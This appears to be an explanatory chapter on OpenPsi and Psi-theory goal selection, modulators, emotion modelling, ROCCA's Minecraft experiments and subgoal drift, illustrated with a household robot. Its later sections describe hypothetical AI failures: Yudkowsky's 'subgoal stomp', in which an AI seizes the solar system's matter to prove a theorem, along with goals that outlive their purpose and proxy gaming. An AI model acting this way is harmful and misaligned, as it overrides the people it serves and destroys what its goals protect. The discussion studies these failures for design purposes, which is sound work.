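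The number of rules serving a goal also affects how often the robot pursues it. Suppose the designers add nine variants of "follow visitor", such as following visitors into the kitchen or the garden, and all ten rules apply with a weight of 0.036 each. Their combined weight is 0.36, so the robot now goes to its charger only one time in six. The weight on novelty hasn't changed, but more rules now serve it. A robot with a handful of movement rules and a large library of chat rules would be especially prone to this problem. *World Models* describes how OpenPsi sorted rules into classes and let designers give each class its own goal and priority. This could help, because a system could settle on a goal first and then compare only the rules that serve it.

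Repeated random selection gives the robot chances to correct some poor choices, but it also makes the robot almost certain to select an unlikely rule eventually. If the robot can choose again every minute under the same conditions, the chance that it passes up the charger three times in a row is only 1 in 27. But a rule with a 1% chance of selection in each cycle has about a 63% chance of running at least once in 100 cycles. A low strength or a low urge therefore won't reliably keep the robot off the stairs. Designers who never want it to use them can put the restriction in the rule's context, because under the product formula a context that evaluates to zero excludes the rule completely.

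Some randomness is useful because a robot that never tries an unfamiliar action can't learn whether it works. Geisweiller pointed out in the 2019 discussion that OpenCog's general rule engine, the URE, already used Thompson sampling, a method designed for this. For each option, the system draws a success rate from the range that the evidence makes plausible, then takes the option with the highest draw. An action with little evidence behind it sometimes gets a high draw, so the system tries it. As the evidence grows, the draws settle near the true rates and the system nearly always takes the better option. With proportional selection, by contrast, the robot in the table would still follow the visitor a third of the time after 10,000 trips to the charger. Geisweiller thought the engine's control mechanism could be used more broadly, but ferrouswheel considered moving OpenPsi onto the URE too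 big a task for the project at hand.

Other designs in the same family choose differently. The simulated Psi agents in *Group Cohesion in Multi-Agent Scenarios as an Emergent Behavior* combine the size of a need with the satisfaction they expect from a plan, its chance of success, its urgency and their own competence, then always act on the strongest motive. Under this rule, the household robot would go to its charger whenever energy ranked first. The agents' choices are easier to predict from the stored numbers, but they are prone to "motive fluttering", the same problem that could keep the robot going back and forth to its charger. The 2026 design by Mikeda and Goertzel also scores candidate actions, by blending a fast evaluation with a slower one.

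### Planning backwards from a goal

If somebody closes the door between the robot and its charger, the context of "go to charger" no longer holds, so the rule's weight is zero. The robot follows the visitor, even though energy is its most urgent demand, because no rule connects a closed door with charging. The designers could add such a rule, but they can't anticipate every obstacle in a house.

A backward chainer is a program that starts from a desired conclusion and searches for stored beliefs that would lead to it. Here the desired conclusion is a charged battery, and the chainer would find that docking charges it. Docking requires a clear path, and a clear path requires an open door. If another stored belief is that people open the door when the robot asks, the robot can plan to ask someone, then drive to the charger and dock. If people open the door seven times in ten and docking then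 works nine times in ten, the plan should succeed with probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, provided the two chances are independent.

The goal has more control over behaviour here than it has in rule selection. The robot asks about the door only because doing so leads to a charged battery, and an inspector could trace the request back to the goal through the beliefs in between. The search can take a long time when it has many beliefs to combine. It can also find steps that no designer wrote or approved, such as asking the owner at three in the morning.

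Vepstas raised the related question of whether a robot should wave hello while brandishing a knife. Geisweiller answered that if the system had rules about waving knives, PLN could use them to estimate how likely something bad was to happen. A selector that considers only the greeting rule's goal would not detect the danger. A planner using PLN would also fail to detect it if the system had no beliefs about knives, or if nothing triggered a check for harm.

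A planner also needs a goal. Priya (2017), in *Setting Goals and Actions as OpenPsi Rules*, wanted a system to find out who eats chicken feet from facts such as where people live and what they like. Goertzel replied that the most direct method was to ask the backward chainer. Alternatively, a program could keep raising the STI of the question, and a psi-rule could specify that finding an answer serves a goal called "learn new things". He called this "somewhat elaborate for a simple thing". For a robot, the second method has the advantage of making the question compete with other goals. A backward chainer will keep working on a question even when the robot's battery is running out, unless another part of the system, such as the urges, selects its questions.

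OpenPsi's developers discussed this kind of planning for years, but they built a rule selector. In June 2016, Geisweiller explained how reasoning could estimate whether an action would achieve its goal, but added, "But for now the action selection is simpler." He also said that the backward chainer was unfinished. By September, according to *World Models*, OpenCog's chainers could search for sequences of rules linking a starting point to an end point, but developers used them mainly for PLN. In January 2017, Goertzel told Priya that the backward chainer was a few hours away from being ready for her sort of problem.

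Another obstacle Vepstas described in the 2018 discussion that CICS-Oleg started was that OpenPsi could not carry a variable from one rule to the next. This ruled out many ordinary plans. For example, if one rule finds a cup and another delivers it, the second has to refer to the same cup. Geisweiller thought the URE could handle this. Vepstas agreed that it probably could, but said it had seemed like overkill or too hard to use when he tried to coordinate a small number of chat and movement rules.

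Later work on planning took place largely outside OpenPsi. In August 2021, Michele Thiella sent the mailing list a first draft of a program for a blocks world, a standard exercise in which a planner rearranges stacks of blocks. Nil (2021) suggested giving the backward chainer the initial and final states and leaving the sequence of actions as the unknown. OpenCog's obsolete repository also directs visitors to ROCCA, the Rational OpenCog Controlled Agent, a separate combination of OpenCog components that learns with the pattern miner and reasons with PLN. ROCCA operates in Minecraft and in OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments. A system labelled "OpenPsi" may therefore not be able to plan.

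In Goertzel's design the two methods work together. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* treats planning as a way of learning new rules whose actions are whole plans. The robot could work out its answer to the closed door once, store it as a psi-rule with a strength of 0.63, and then weigh it against its other rules. With an urge of 0.4 and an STI of 0.2, this rule would have a weight of about 0.05, compared with 0.036 for following the visitor, so the robot would ask for the door to be opened about 58% of the time. Planning would have given the robot a way to reach the charger, but whether it used that plan would still depend partly on attention and chance.

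## Setting the modulators that change how the system acts

In OpenPsi, the robot weighs its rules again in each decision cycle, so it can turn back halfway to the charger because a visitor has spoken. Psi theory uses modulators to limit this switching between goals. According to Bach, they are meant to simplify the agent's thinking by controlling the width, depth and bias of its operations on its mental representations. The designers who wrote the robot's goals must also set the modulators, and one poor setting can keep the robot from ever acting on one of its goals.

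### The four modulators

Psi theory has four main modulators:

- *Arousal*, also called activation, sets how ready the agent is to act. High arousal makes it react faster, respond more strongly to what it senses and spend more energy on its actions.
- *Resolution level* sets how much detail the agent considers. At a high level the robot compares several routes to its charger, and at a low level it takes the first one it finds.
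- *Selection threshold* sets how far another goal has to outweigh the current one before the agent switches.
- *Securing threshold*, or securing rate, governs how often the agent checks its surroundings instead of attending to its own plans.

Bach also counts the agent's estimates of its competence and certainty as modulators. He includes the pleasure and distress signals that produce valence, which is the overall pleasantness of the agent's state.

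The modulators' names vary between versions. Bach's slides place "focus" beside the resolution level, whereas Mikeda and Goertzel, in their set of six modulators for conversation, use "focus" for the selection threshold and include the securing threshold in it. It therefore helps to check the code that uses a stored number called "focus" before changing the number.

### Calculating a modulator from the urges

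Designers normally write a formula that calculates a modulator's value from the current needs and urges rather than setting it permanently, so the same robot can be calm at one time and hurried at another. A version of MicroPsi that came after OpenPsi shows how such a calculation can work.

That version distinguishes an urge's strength from its urgency, which rises as the time left to satisfy the need runs out. A mild need can be urgent if the chance to satisfy it is about to pass. To combine several urges, MicroPsi adds each new one only in proportion to the room left below a limit $L$, the largest weight on any need. For two urges $s_1$ and $s_2$, the total is:

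$$S = s_1 + s_2\left(1 - \frac{s_1}{L}\right)$$

It combines the urgencies in the same way and computes a target for arousal:

$$\text{arousal} = \frac{S_{\text{urge}} + S_{\text{urgency}}}{L} - 1$$

The result runs from −1, when no need presses at all, to 1.

The household robot has urges of 0.4 for energy and 0.05 for novelty, and its largest weight is 1.0, so the combined urge is 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.43. If only energy is urgent, at 0.2, the arousal target is 0.43 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.37, and the robot is fairly calm. If the battery drops from 0.3 to 0.1, the energy urge rises to 0.6 and the combined urge to 0.62. With only a few minutes of charge left, the urgency might be 0.8, and the target would then be 0.62 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.42.

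Arousal moves toward this target gradually, because each modulator has a volatility that limits how fast it changes. In a simple version, the modulator covers a fixed share of the remaining distance in each step. With a share of one quarter, the robot's arousal would go from −0.37 to about 0.09 in three steps, a little over half the way. It would also take time to fall after the robot docked. A log of the urges at a single moment can't fully explain the robot's behaviour at that moment, because its modulators still reflect what happened shortly before.

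MicroPsi's resolution level rises with the strength of the current goal's urge and falls with its urgency. For example, when the robot needs power, it plans carefully if it has an hour to spare but only roughly if it has five minutes. The selection threshold rises with both strength and urgency and falls when the agent's general competence is low, so a robot that keeps failing becomes easier to distract.

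The securing rate also rises when competence is low or the agent is uncertain, but it falls as the leading motive becomes stronger and more urgent. A robot with a nearly flat battery would therefore check its surroundings less often while high arousal makes it act fast, so it could hit a toddler on the floor. MicroPsi gives every modulator a minimum, a maximum, a baseline, a volatility and a decay time. Designers can set the minimum securing rate high enough that the robot keeps checking its surroundings.

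An OpenPsi system may use different formulas, so its owner would have to read the code that updates the modulators. The developer Linas Vepstas described that code in 2018 as "squonky".

### Reading emotions off the settings

Psi theory treats emotions as configurations of urges and modulators, so a program can calculate them from the stored numbers. MicroPsi calculates valence by subtracting the combined pain signals from the combined pleasure signals and dividing the result by the limit. It describes joy as positive valence with high arousal, and bliss as positive valence with a high resolution level.

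A program could follow the robot through these states. While the battery runs down, pain signals push valence below zero, and urgency raises arousal and lowers the resolution level. This pattern could reasonably be labeled "distress". When the robot docks, the rising battery level produces pleasure signals while arousal is still high, so for a few cycles the pattern matches joy. Then arousal falls, and the pattern matches contentment.

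These states are not directed at anything in particular. In Bach's account, an emotion becomes directed at a thing or situation when the agent associates it with a demand that it relieves or frustrates. If the robot repeatedly finds the door to its charger closed when its battery is low, it will come to associate the door with that frustration, and an observer might say it dislikes the door.

The labels are convenient for an owner but lose information. A severe shortage of company could produce the same valence and arousal as a severe shortage of power, so someone who reads "distressed" on a display still has to check the urges to find out what the robot needs. Mikeda and Goertzel call the pattern before an action a feeling and reserve "emotion" for the evaluation of the outcome afterwards. In their design the feeling influences the choice of action, so mislabeling it could change what the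 agent does as well as what it reports.

Members of the project disagree about whether any of this should be called "emotion". In the discussion that CICS-Oleg started, Vepstas wrote that OpenPsi's concept of emotion was incorrect and that emotions "are not what's in openpsi". Goertzel and colleagues concede that this line of work is "in some ways crude and oversimplified", but believe that it adequately explains how emotions connect to the rest of a cognitive system. They also value it as a way to give machines rough analogues of human emotions, though they think a designer will only sometimes want these.

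### The same urges under two thresholds

The effect of the selection threshold is easiest to see with a simple rule in place of OpenPsi's random choice. Every ten minutes, the robot compares its urges and leaves its current goal only if another urge is larger than the one behind that goal by more than the threshold.

Suppose two robots each start with an urge for energy of 0.40 and an urge for company of 0.35. Every ten minutes a robot spends on one demand lowers that urge by 0.10, to a minimum of zero, and raises the other urge by 0.05. The urge for company cannot exceed 0.50. One robot has a threshold of 0.02 and the other has 0.60.

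| Minute | Low threshold: energy / company urge | Next goal | High threshold: energy / company urge | Next goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 / 0.35 | Energy | 0.40 / 0.35 | Energy |
| 10 | 0.30 / 0.40 | Company | 0.30 / 0.40 | Energy |
| 20 | 0.35 / 0.30 | Energy | 0.20 / 0.45 | Energy |
| 30 | 0.25 / 0.35 | Company | 0.10 / 0.50 | Energy |
| 40 | 0.30 / 0.25 | Energy | 0 / 0.50 | Energy |
| 50 | 0.20 / 0.30 | Company | 0 / 0.50 | Energy |

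The robot with the low threshold changes goals five times in 50 minutes and spends half the hour on its charger and half with the family. The other robot spends the whole hour on its charger. Its battery enters the target range after 40 minutes, but the robot stays on the charger because the company urge can never exceed the energy urge by more than 0.50. It will stay there indefinitely unless the designers change the rule or another urge gets large enough.

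The two robots have the same goals, weights, target ranges and starting readings in their databases.

The table leaves out travel, so the low threshold may not be better. If every change of goal required five minutes of driving, the restless robot would spend 25 minutes driving. A threshold of 0.22 works better here. The robot charges for 20 minutes, then stays with the family for the remaining 40, and its two urges add up to 0.45 at the end of the hour. The restless robot reaches the same total if travel takes no time, but it needs four more trips.

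A high threshold also gives a lot of influence to whichever goal is chosen first. If company starts at 0.40 and energy at 0.35, the robot with the 0.60 threshold goes to the family and stays for an hour, until the energy urge reaches 0.65. It then sets off for its charger with the battery at 5%. The starting difference of 0.05 therefore determines whether the family gets an hour of company or none.

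Psi theory reduces this effect by making the threshold adaptive. Suppose the threshold is always half the current goal's urge. After 20 minutes of charging, the energy urge has fallen to 0.20, so the threshold is 0.10. The urge for company is now 0.25 higher than the energy urge, which exceeds the threshold, so the robot leaves the charger. An adaptive threshold keeps the robot on a goal while the need is strong and makes switching easier as the need eases. This works well for charging, but less well for company if the urge runs out just as the family's conversation gets interesting.

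Other designers of agents with several needs have also had to address persistence. Rohlfshagen and Bryson, in *Improved Animal-Like Maintenance of Homeostatic Goals via Flexible Latching*, propose a mechanism for agents that keep several quantities in balance. The AHA Model, a simulation of animal-like agents, lets only one emotional or motivational state be active at a time. In any such design, the rule for switching between states strongly affects what the agent accomplishes, because the other motives have to wait.

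### The simulations in the game world

OpenPsi's developers first tried the model on simple characters. In a 2011 doctoral thesis, Zhenhua Cai implemented it in OpenCog Classic for virtual agents exploring a 3D world. A follow-up journal paper in 2012 reported that the agents' emotions could emerge from their interaction with the environment. In this kind of model, that means nobody has to script a particular emotion for a particular event.

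In the 2013 experiments by Cai and colleagues, the virtual robot lived in a game world inspired by Minecraft, a game in which players explore and build with blocks. The researchers simulated three scenarios and concluded that the emergent emotions "fit quite well with these circumstances". This is an observer's judgement about whether the emotion the model produced is plausible given what happened to the robot.

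They also examined how the emotions changed over time, using Lewis's dynamic theory of emotions, in which an emotional episode passes through phases of trigger, self-amplification and settling. A household robot might hear a crash, become more aroused, therefore react more strongly to the next noise, and end up on high alert for several minutes. The 2012 paper *Dynamics of a computational affective model inspired by Dörner's PSI theory* claimed only hints of these phases. A year later, Cai and colleagues claimed to have observed evidence of them.

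The phases are weaker support for the model than they may seem, because very simple feedback produces the same shape. Suppose a noise raises some quantity $a$ from 0 to 0.05, and in every later step $a$ grows by $0.8a(1-a)$. It rises to 0.09, 0.15, 0.26, 0.41, 0.60 and 0.79, then levels off near 1. The sequence has a trigger, a period of self-amplification and a stable end, though the formula contains no needs, goals or psychology. If OpenPsi's modulators and urges reinforce one another within fixed limits, we should expect similar curves. These would show that the model can behave as Lewis describes, but many other models can too.

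None of these results show whether the robot kept to its goals. After an hour alone on its charger, the high-threshold robot has the maximum urge for company and probably a negative valence, and a program would label it lonely. That label fits the circumstances, so the robot is a success by the standard of plausible emotions, even though it is doing nothing about its demand for company, which its designers considered as important as power.

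Researchers could test how well the robot maintains its goals in the same game world by recording how long each demand stays within its range, then changing a weight or a threshold and running the scenario again. They wouldn't need to judge the robot's emotions, because a robot with implausible moods might still be very good at keeping its demands within range.

### "Two unrelated ideas"

The developers' complaint that OpenPsi joins two unrelated things is partly about this gap between moods and goals. In March 2018, replying to CICS-Oleg, Vepstas called OpenPsi an ongoing experiment and said its result was that the software should be split into a selector, which would work out which steps lead to a goal, and a psychological model, which would deal with questions such as "If I feel happy, what goals should I have?" He and others had tried to separate the two.

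The developer amebel replied the next day that the code needed no further separation because it already consisted of two modules, openpsi and openpsi dynamics, the second of which contained the psychological part. He suggested renaming the selector after goal-oriented action planning, a technique from the games industry, to end the confusion.

Vepstas returned to the matter in November and proposed checking whether the selector could run without the dynamics. If it could, the developers should move the dynamics to another directory; otherwise, the two were not yet separate. This is a better test than counting modules because code in separate files can still depend on shared variables.

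The criticism was sharper in the 2019 discussion *OpenPsi assumption of context-free goal fulfilment seems incorrect*. When ferrouswheel asked whether one of OpenPsi's assumptions was fundamental to Psi theory, another participant's reply began, "Don't say 'Psi theory'." The participant wrote that selecting rules to achieve goals was a classic problem in mathematical optimisation and had nothing to do with OpenPsi's theory of psychology. They considered that theory not very good and said other papers offered far better models that were mostly just as simple. The planned cleanup would separate the components and document how to use them together or independently, but OpenCog never marked it as finished.

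There is a strong practical case for separating the rule selector from the model of human emotion. Engineers can test the selector by checking whether it picks the rules that best serve the goals, but they have to test the emotion model by comparing it with people. A warehouse robot needs the selector and has little need for the emotion model. Without that model, its operators would also have fewer places to look for the cause of a bad choice.

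"Unrelated" is too strong if it describes Psi theory as well as the code. *PSI: A computational architecture of cognition, motivation, and emotion* (2013) presents the theory as a model of all three kinds of process and how they interact. Bach includes the selection threshold among the factors that turn a motive into an intention. A developer who removes the psychological part therefore also removes this threshold, which is the theory's means of keeping an agent on one task. None of the four inputs to the selector described in the previous section does this, so its designers would have to add persistence in some other way, such as a fixed bonus for the current goal.

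### Whether modulators change only the manner of action

Mikeda and Goertzel claim that needs determine what the agent pursues and modulators determine how it pursues it. This is true of the stored goals in one important respect, because raising the selection threshold does not change a goal's wording, weight or target range. A rule that forbids the modulator code to write to goals is also worth having, because it leaves an inspector one less way the goals could change to check. Much of what arousal does affects only how the agent acts, as when a robot reaches the same charger whether it drives quickly or slowly.

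The threshold, by contrast, determined whether the company goal in the table received half the robot's time or none of it. Mikeda and Goertzel themselves describe their focus modulator as regulating the stability of active goals, and a goal that stays active for longer leaves less time for the others. Their claim therefore holds for the list of goals but not for what the system achieves, which is what matters for its effective motivation.

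Other modulators can have similar effects. At a low resolution level, a planner might stop searching before it finds the option of asking someone to open a door, and the robot would run out of power beside the closed door. The robot would seem uninterested in charging, even though it failed because the search was too shallow.

A modulator can also influence what the agent learns. One implementation of MicroPsi uses the selection threshold to strengthen the pleasure and pain signals of the need the agent is currently serving. Suppose charging gives a robot a satisfaction signal of 0.2, and a high threshold multiplies it by 1.5. The robot then learns from a signal of 0.3 and forms a stronger association between its energy urge and the charger, which remains after the threshold returns to normal. In Psi theory, the agent's goal situations come from these learned associations, so a modulator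 can influence which situations the agent pursues without rewriting a top-level goal.

The modulators are calculated from both the agent's needs and constants that the designers choose, so their effects can't be attributed to the needs alone. Each of the four modulators has a baseline, minimum, maximum, volatility and decay time, which makes 20 numbers outside the goal list. Two robots with identical needs but different constants can behave quite differently.

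The designers can check the threshold against the highest value each urge can reach. Under the simple switching rule, an urge that never rises above the threshold can't displace another goal, even one that the robot has already satisfied. The novelty urge never exceeds 0.25, so a fixed threshold of 0.3 would look moderate but prevent novelty from ever interrupting another goal. The designers can keep the threshold below 0.25, or they can make the robot drop a goal as soon as its demand enters the target range. The second option would get the robot off its charger after 40 minutes, with the battery at 70%.

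## Letting the system form its own subgoals

The robot's designers don't know where its owner will put the charger or when the family comes home, so they can't write every goal it will need. The robot has to form some subgoals itself, such as being in the hall at six. It may adopt new ones every day, and they determine most of what it does from hour to hour. If a subgoal is wrong or out of date, the robot can get further from achieving its top-level goals, even though those goals haven't changed.

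### Association, inference and refinement

In Psi theory and MicroPsi, an agent forms subgoals the same way it forms goals, by association with relief. If the robot usually crosses the hall on the way to the dock, it can learn that being in the hall helps, and reaching the hall becomes a subgoal. The robot doesn't need to know why the hall helps, only that relief tends to follow.

Dörner's own agent ran in a simulated landscape. In *Das Leben von Ψ* ("The Life of Psi"), Dörner, Schaub and Detje describe a world of 45 places that combine features such as a pond, a cave, a hazelnut bush or a vegetable patch. The agent recognises these features from black-and-white patterns and has to find out which places help it satisfy which needs.

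PLN forms subgoals by inference, working back from a goal to its preconditions, as in the plan to ask someone to open the door to the charger. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), an early design for benevolent AI, shows how a subgoal can get its value from the goal it serves, called its parent. In one example, the parent is worth 14.81, and an event with an 83% chance of leading to it is worth 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. If the parent's value drops to 10.06, the event's value drops to 8.35. The subgoal has no value of its own, so its value changes as soon as the parent's does. A learned association, by contrast, stays in place until new experience weakens it.

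CogPrime's design adds a process called goal refinement, which creates subgoals, merges those that overlap and removes those the system no longer needs. For example, the robot might create "be in the hall at six" and "greet people at the door", merge them, and remove the merged subgoal when the family's routine changes. Removal matters most for limiting drift, because a system that only adds subgoals will eventually hold some that no longer make sense. Goertzel and colleagues include goal refinement in the cognitive model for Hyperon.

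Simulated Psi agents have used association, and ROCCA, the OpenCog agent that operates in Minecraft, has used inference. Goal refinement is part of the CogPrime design, much of which nobody has built, so an existing OpenCog robot may not refine its own subgoals.

### ROCCA and the locked house

ROCCA uses a simplified OpenPsi without urges or modulators. It stores its plans in the same form as psi-rules, with a set number of time steps between the action and the goal (Geisweiller and Yusuf, 2023, *Rational OpenCog Controlled Agent*).

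Geisweiller and Yusuf tested the agent in a small Minecraft world with a locked house full of diamonds and a key nearby. To earn a reward, the agent had to fetch the key, unlock the door and collect a diamond. They made this easier by replacing the game's basic controls with actions such as "go to the key" and "go to the house". The agent acted at random for 50 cycles, spent a few hours learning from its observations, and then acted for another 50 cycles.

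During the learning phase, the pattern miner found short regularities. One, with a strength of 0.833, was that going to the house while holding the key puts the agent inside one step later. The miner can also look for longer plans, but in the worst case the computation and the number of observations it needs both grow exponentially with the number of actions. PLN therefore joined short plans together. It inferred that an agent that goes to the key from outside will still be outside and will now hold the key, which is the context in which going to the house works. Similar inferences produced the full plan of going to the key, then the house, then the diamond, with a reward after three steps.

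That plan had a strength of 0.833, which would match five successes in six tries, and a confidence of 0.005, which was low because the agent had little evidence. The agent learned on its own that fetching the key led to the reward, but its designers had supplied the action of fetching the key and the perception of holding it.

The agent's total reward was about 5 in the first run and two to four times as much in the second, depending on the random seed and other settings. Geisweiller and Yusuf describe these results as preliminary and warn that tests in such a simple environment may be a poor guide to ROCCA's overall performance. OpenCog's project description also lists OpenAI Gym environments as a target, but the 2023 results come only from Minecraft.

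The experiment shows that an OpenCog agent can learn useful intermediate steps, but it could reveal very little about drift. ROCCA had one constant goal, gaining a reward, so there was no other goal for its subgoals to harm. The house, key and diamonds also worked the same way throughout, so no plan became outdated.

One part of ROCCA's design guards against drift. When the agent selects a plan with several actions, it performs only the first and then chooses again. It never stores a step such as "hold the key" as a separate goal that could outlast the plan.

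### A wrong estimate of what serves the parent goal

Yudkowsky points out that an agent's actions depend as much on its model of the world as on its goals. For example, a mind that wants a wet sponge and believes that fire makes sponges wet will set the sponge on fire. Someone who inspected only its goals would find nothing wrong with them.

Association makes some of these errors more likely. Yudkowsky imagines a system that values loud noises and notices lightning whenever there is thunder. If desirability spreads between associated things, the system comes to value flashes too and switches its monitor on and off, although no noise follows. Psi theory is less vulnerable to this error because the agent learns from satisfaction signals. Flashing the monitor would produce no such signal, so the association should weaken.

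A partly correct association is harder to get rid of. The robot that stays near its charger for company may find it there only because the charger is in the hall, where people walk past. As long as the charger stays in the hall, associating company with the charger or with the hall leads to the same behaviour. If the owner moves the charger to the cellar, the robot follows it and waits there for company.

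ROCCA chose its actions at random in its first run, which gave it some protection against this kind of mistake. When an agent picks actions at random, its reasons for acting can't explain why one action succeeds more often than another. A household robot can't spend its first month acting at random, so it has to learn mostly from actions it already expects to work.

People misjudge their subgoals too. In *Goals and Meta-Goals*, Goertzel (2010) recalls thinking that he gave equal weight to making money and building advanced AI at his company Webmind. In hindsight, his actions fitted a split of about 70% AI and 30% money, because he had overestimated how much his research served the money goal. If Webmind had stored his goals in a database, it would have shown a link from research to money with too high a strength.

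### When the charger breaks

A correct estimate can become wrong when the world changes. Suppose docking has charged the robot in 90 of 100 attempts, which gives the subgoal "get to the dock" a strength of 0.9. Then the charger breaks, and docking fails the next 20 times. If the strength is a simple success rate, it is still 90/120, or 0.75, although the true rate is now zero. The estimate would fall to 0.5 only after another 60 failures.

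Meanwhile, the robot becomes more confident in its estimate, even though the estimate is now much less accurate. ROCCA's formulas for turning truth values into evidence imply a confidence of $n/(n+k)$, where $n$ is the number of observations and $k$ is a parameter that Geisweiller and Yusuf set to 100 in one example. With that value, the 20 failures raise the confidence from 0.5 to about 0.55.

Suppose the robot could instead ask someone to plug in a spare cable, which has worked in three of five tries. If it always chose the option with the higher strength, it would try the dead charger 50 times before the two options tied at 0.6. Thompson sampling, which ROCCA uses, would try the cable sooner because the robot has so little evidence about it. After 20 failures at the charger, the cable would get the higher draw about one time in five, and the robot would probably have tried it at least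 once by then.

Faster forgetting also shortens the lag. In a simple version, the robot updates its estimate $e$ after each attempt:

$$e \leftarrow e + a(r - e)$$

Here $r$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and $a$ is the forgetting rate. Each failure multiplies the estimate by $1-a$.

| Failures since the break | Full record | Forgetting rate 0.1 | Forgetting rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
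| 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

With a forgetting rate of 0.3, the robot nearly gives up on the dock after five failures. But two failures in a row lower its estimate for a working charger below one half. A charger that fails one time in ten will fail twice in a row about once in every 110 attempts, so the robot would keep abandoning a charger that usually works.

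A rate of 0.1 avoids most of these false alarms, since the estimate starts at 0.9 and falls below one half only after six failures in a row. However, the robot's memory is short, equivalent to about 19 attempts. If one charger works 90% of the time and another 80%, the robot would rank them in the wrong order roughly one time in five. With full records of 100 attempts on each, it would do so about one time in 40.

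Forgetting can also erase knowledge the robot rarely uses. If its estimates fade with time, it may no longer know by summer that the spare cable worked in January.

The robot could instead keep its full record and watch for sudden changes. If the charger still worked nine times in ten, and its failures were independent, the probability of three failures in a row would be only 1 in 1,000. The robot could treat this as a sign that something had changed and start a new record. Better still, if it noticed that docking fails when the light on the dock is off, it could add the light to the rule's context. It would then stop going to the broken charger and still have its old estimate when somebody repaired the charger. This works only if the robot's sensors can distinguish a working charger from a broken one.

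Geisweiller and Yusuf leave forgetting to future research. They mention it as a possible way to keep ROCCA fast, because its decision cycle slows down as observations and plans accumulate. A household robot would also need to forget in order to stay accurate.

### A subgoal that outlives its reason

Goertzel uses the term "subgoal alienation" for cases where a subgoal persists after the system has abandoned the goal it came from. For example, some people take a dull, well-paid job to save for something else, and after a while the job becomes an end in itself. He adds that for others, the pay may have been the main goal all along. An observer who sees only that a person stays in the job can't easily tell which explanation is right.

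The household robot could do something similar. Suppose it learns to inspect the kitchen cupboards because they often contain something new. The owner finds this annoying and deletes the novelty goal, but the robot has stored "inspect the cupboards" as a separate goal with its own rules. The robot will keep inspecting the cupboards unless deleting the novelty goal also removes that subgoal.

Yudkowsky describes an extreme case in which a system has a single goal that it can permanently complete. After it succeeds, no action is worth more than any other. If some subgoals still have their old labels because the change hasn't reached them, the system might pick one and keep pursuing it. It might also stop or act at random.

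The online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* calls the wider phenomenon "goal alienation" and traces it to what the psychologist Gordon Allport called functional autonomy in 1937. The book describes it in NARS, a reasoning system designed to work with insufficient knowledge and resources. NARS processes a derived goal independently of its parent. This has practical advantages, because another goal may still depend on the derived one, or the parent may become active again.

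The book goes further and treats alienation as inevitable in any truly intelligent system, crediting it with much that people admire, such as enjoying music for its own sake or doing science for pleasure. This defence is reasonable for people, who are free to change what they care about, but less persuasive for a household robot whose owner wants it to stop inspecting the cupboards. The book's argument from limited resources also shows only that a system can't check every goal all the time. It could still check the few dozen that most affect its behaviour.

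### A subgoal that helps one goal and harms another

Suppose the robot learns that it charges most reliably at six in the evening, when nobody else is using the socket. It adopts the subgoal "charge at six", which serves its energy goal. But the family is at home and talkative only between six and eight, so charging then makes the robot miss most of its chances for company.

The robot's two top-level goals are compatible, because it could charge at noon. Goertzel calls the conflict between its subgoals "subgoal inconsistency", meaning that achieving the subgoals of one top-level goal tends to set back those of another. He warns that this can make even consistent top-level goals very hard to achieve. A careful check of the top-level goals could therefore miss the problem that makes the robot unavailable every evening.

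In Yudkowsky's best-known example, someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, and the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone. He calls this a "subgoal stomp" because the action destroys what the AI's top-level goals were supposed to protect, probably including the person who wanted the proof. One cause he gives is that the system doesn't look far enough ahead to notice the damage.

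He proposes that the system use quick, local rules to invent a plan, then check the finished plan for wider harm. To save computing power, it would first estimate how much checking an action needs, for example from how much matter the action affects. Dropping a refrigerator from a third-floor window would get a thorough check, but opening a bottle of Coke would not. He expects such mistakes to become rarer as a system gets more intelligent, and small ones to appear in the laboratory before any catastrophe.

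This check could miss "charge at six", because no single charge does noticeable harm, even though a month of them means a month of evenings without company. Yudkowsky describes a related failure he calls autonomic blindness, in which a system makes a large change through many tiny decisions, none of which triggers a check. He thinks designers will almost certainly solve it before an AI can do serious harm, but a household robot could have the problem long before then.

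By contrast, when NARS derives a new goal, it first adjusts a number called a desire-value, which combines the effects of all the goals it has considered so far, and it acts only on events with a high enough value. A robot built this way could weigh the lost company against "charge at six", provided it had already learned that it loses company by charging at that hour. A psi-rule that includes only the energy goal would leave out that loss.

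### A subgoal treated as a goal in itself

Designers can cause this problem by storing a subgoal as a top-level goal. Suppose they want the robot to be good company and believe this means being near people. If they write "stay near people" as the top-level goal, the robot has no reason to move away when someone wants to be alone. Yudkowsky makes the same point about proving the Riemann hypothesis. A person wants the proof for some further purpose, which an AI lacks if the proof is its only top-level goal.

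LessWrong's wiki entry *Subgoal stomp* defines Yudkowsky's term as the replacement of a top-level goal by a subgoal. Yudkowsky also applied it to a system that stomps on its top-level goal by failing to foresee what a subgoal will do, with nothing replaced. The difference matters to an inspector because a replaced goal may show up in the database, but a failure of foresight won't. In the entry's longer text, a manager who wants better software pays a bonus for every bug her staff find and fix. Her engineers cooperate to produce plenty of easy bugs, and the software's quality doesn't improve.

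A system can also make this mistake through habit. In Yudkowsky's example, a programmer asks an AI for the time every evening between 6:22 and 6:53 for eight weeks. One day he asks at 7:13, and it answers "Six-thirteen PM" because it has got used to starting with six. The shortcut had served the goal of telling the right time, but here it defeats that goal. Yudkowsky suggests recording where each shortcut came from, so that the system can discard it when its original purpose no longer applies.

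Goertzel argues that subgoal alienation leads a system to create new top-level goals by accident, which makes its goals less consistent and less like the ones its actions pursue. Someone who lists the goals in an AtomSpace without their links may not be able to tell which ones are top-level.

### Whether links to the parent goal are enough

A defender of explicit goals could reply that the database can link every subgoal to its parent, so that the subgoal loses its value when the parent does. Yudkowsky's design depends on such links. He treats subgoals as stored shortcuts. A system with enough computing power would not need them, because it could predict how well each possible action would fulfil its top-level goals. He recommends checking the whole chain from subgoal to top-level goal before a major action, and expects this to take a trivial amount of computation on fast hardware.

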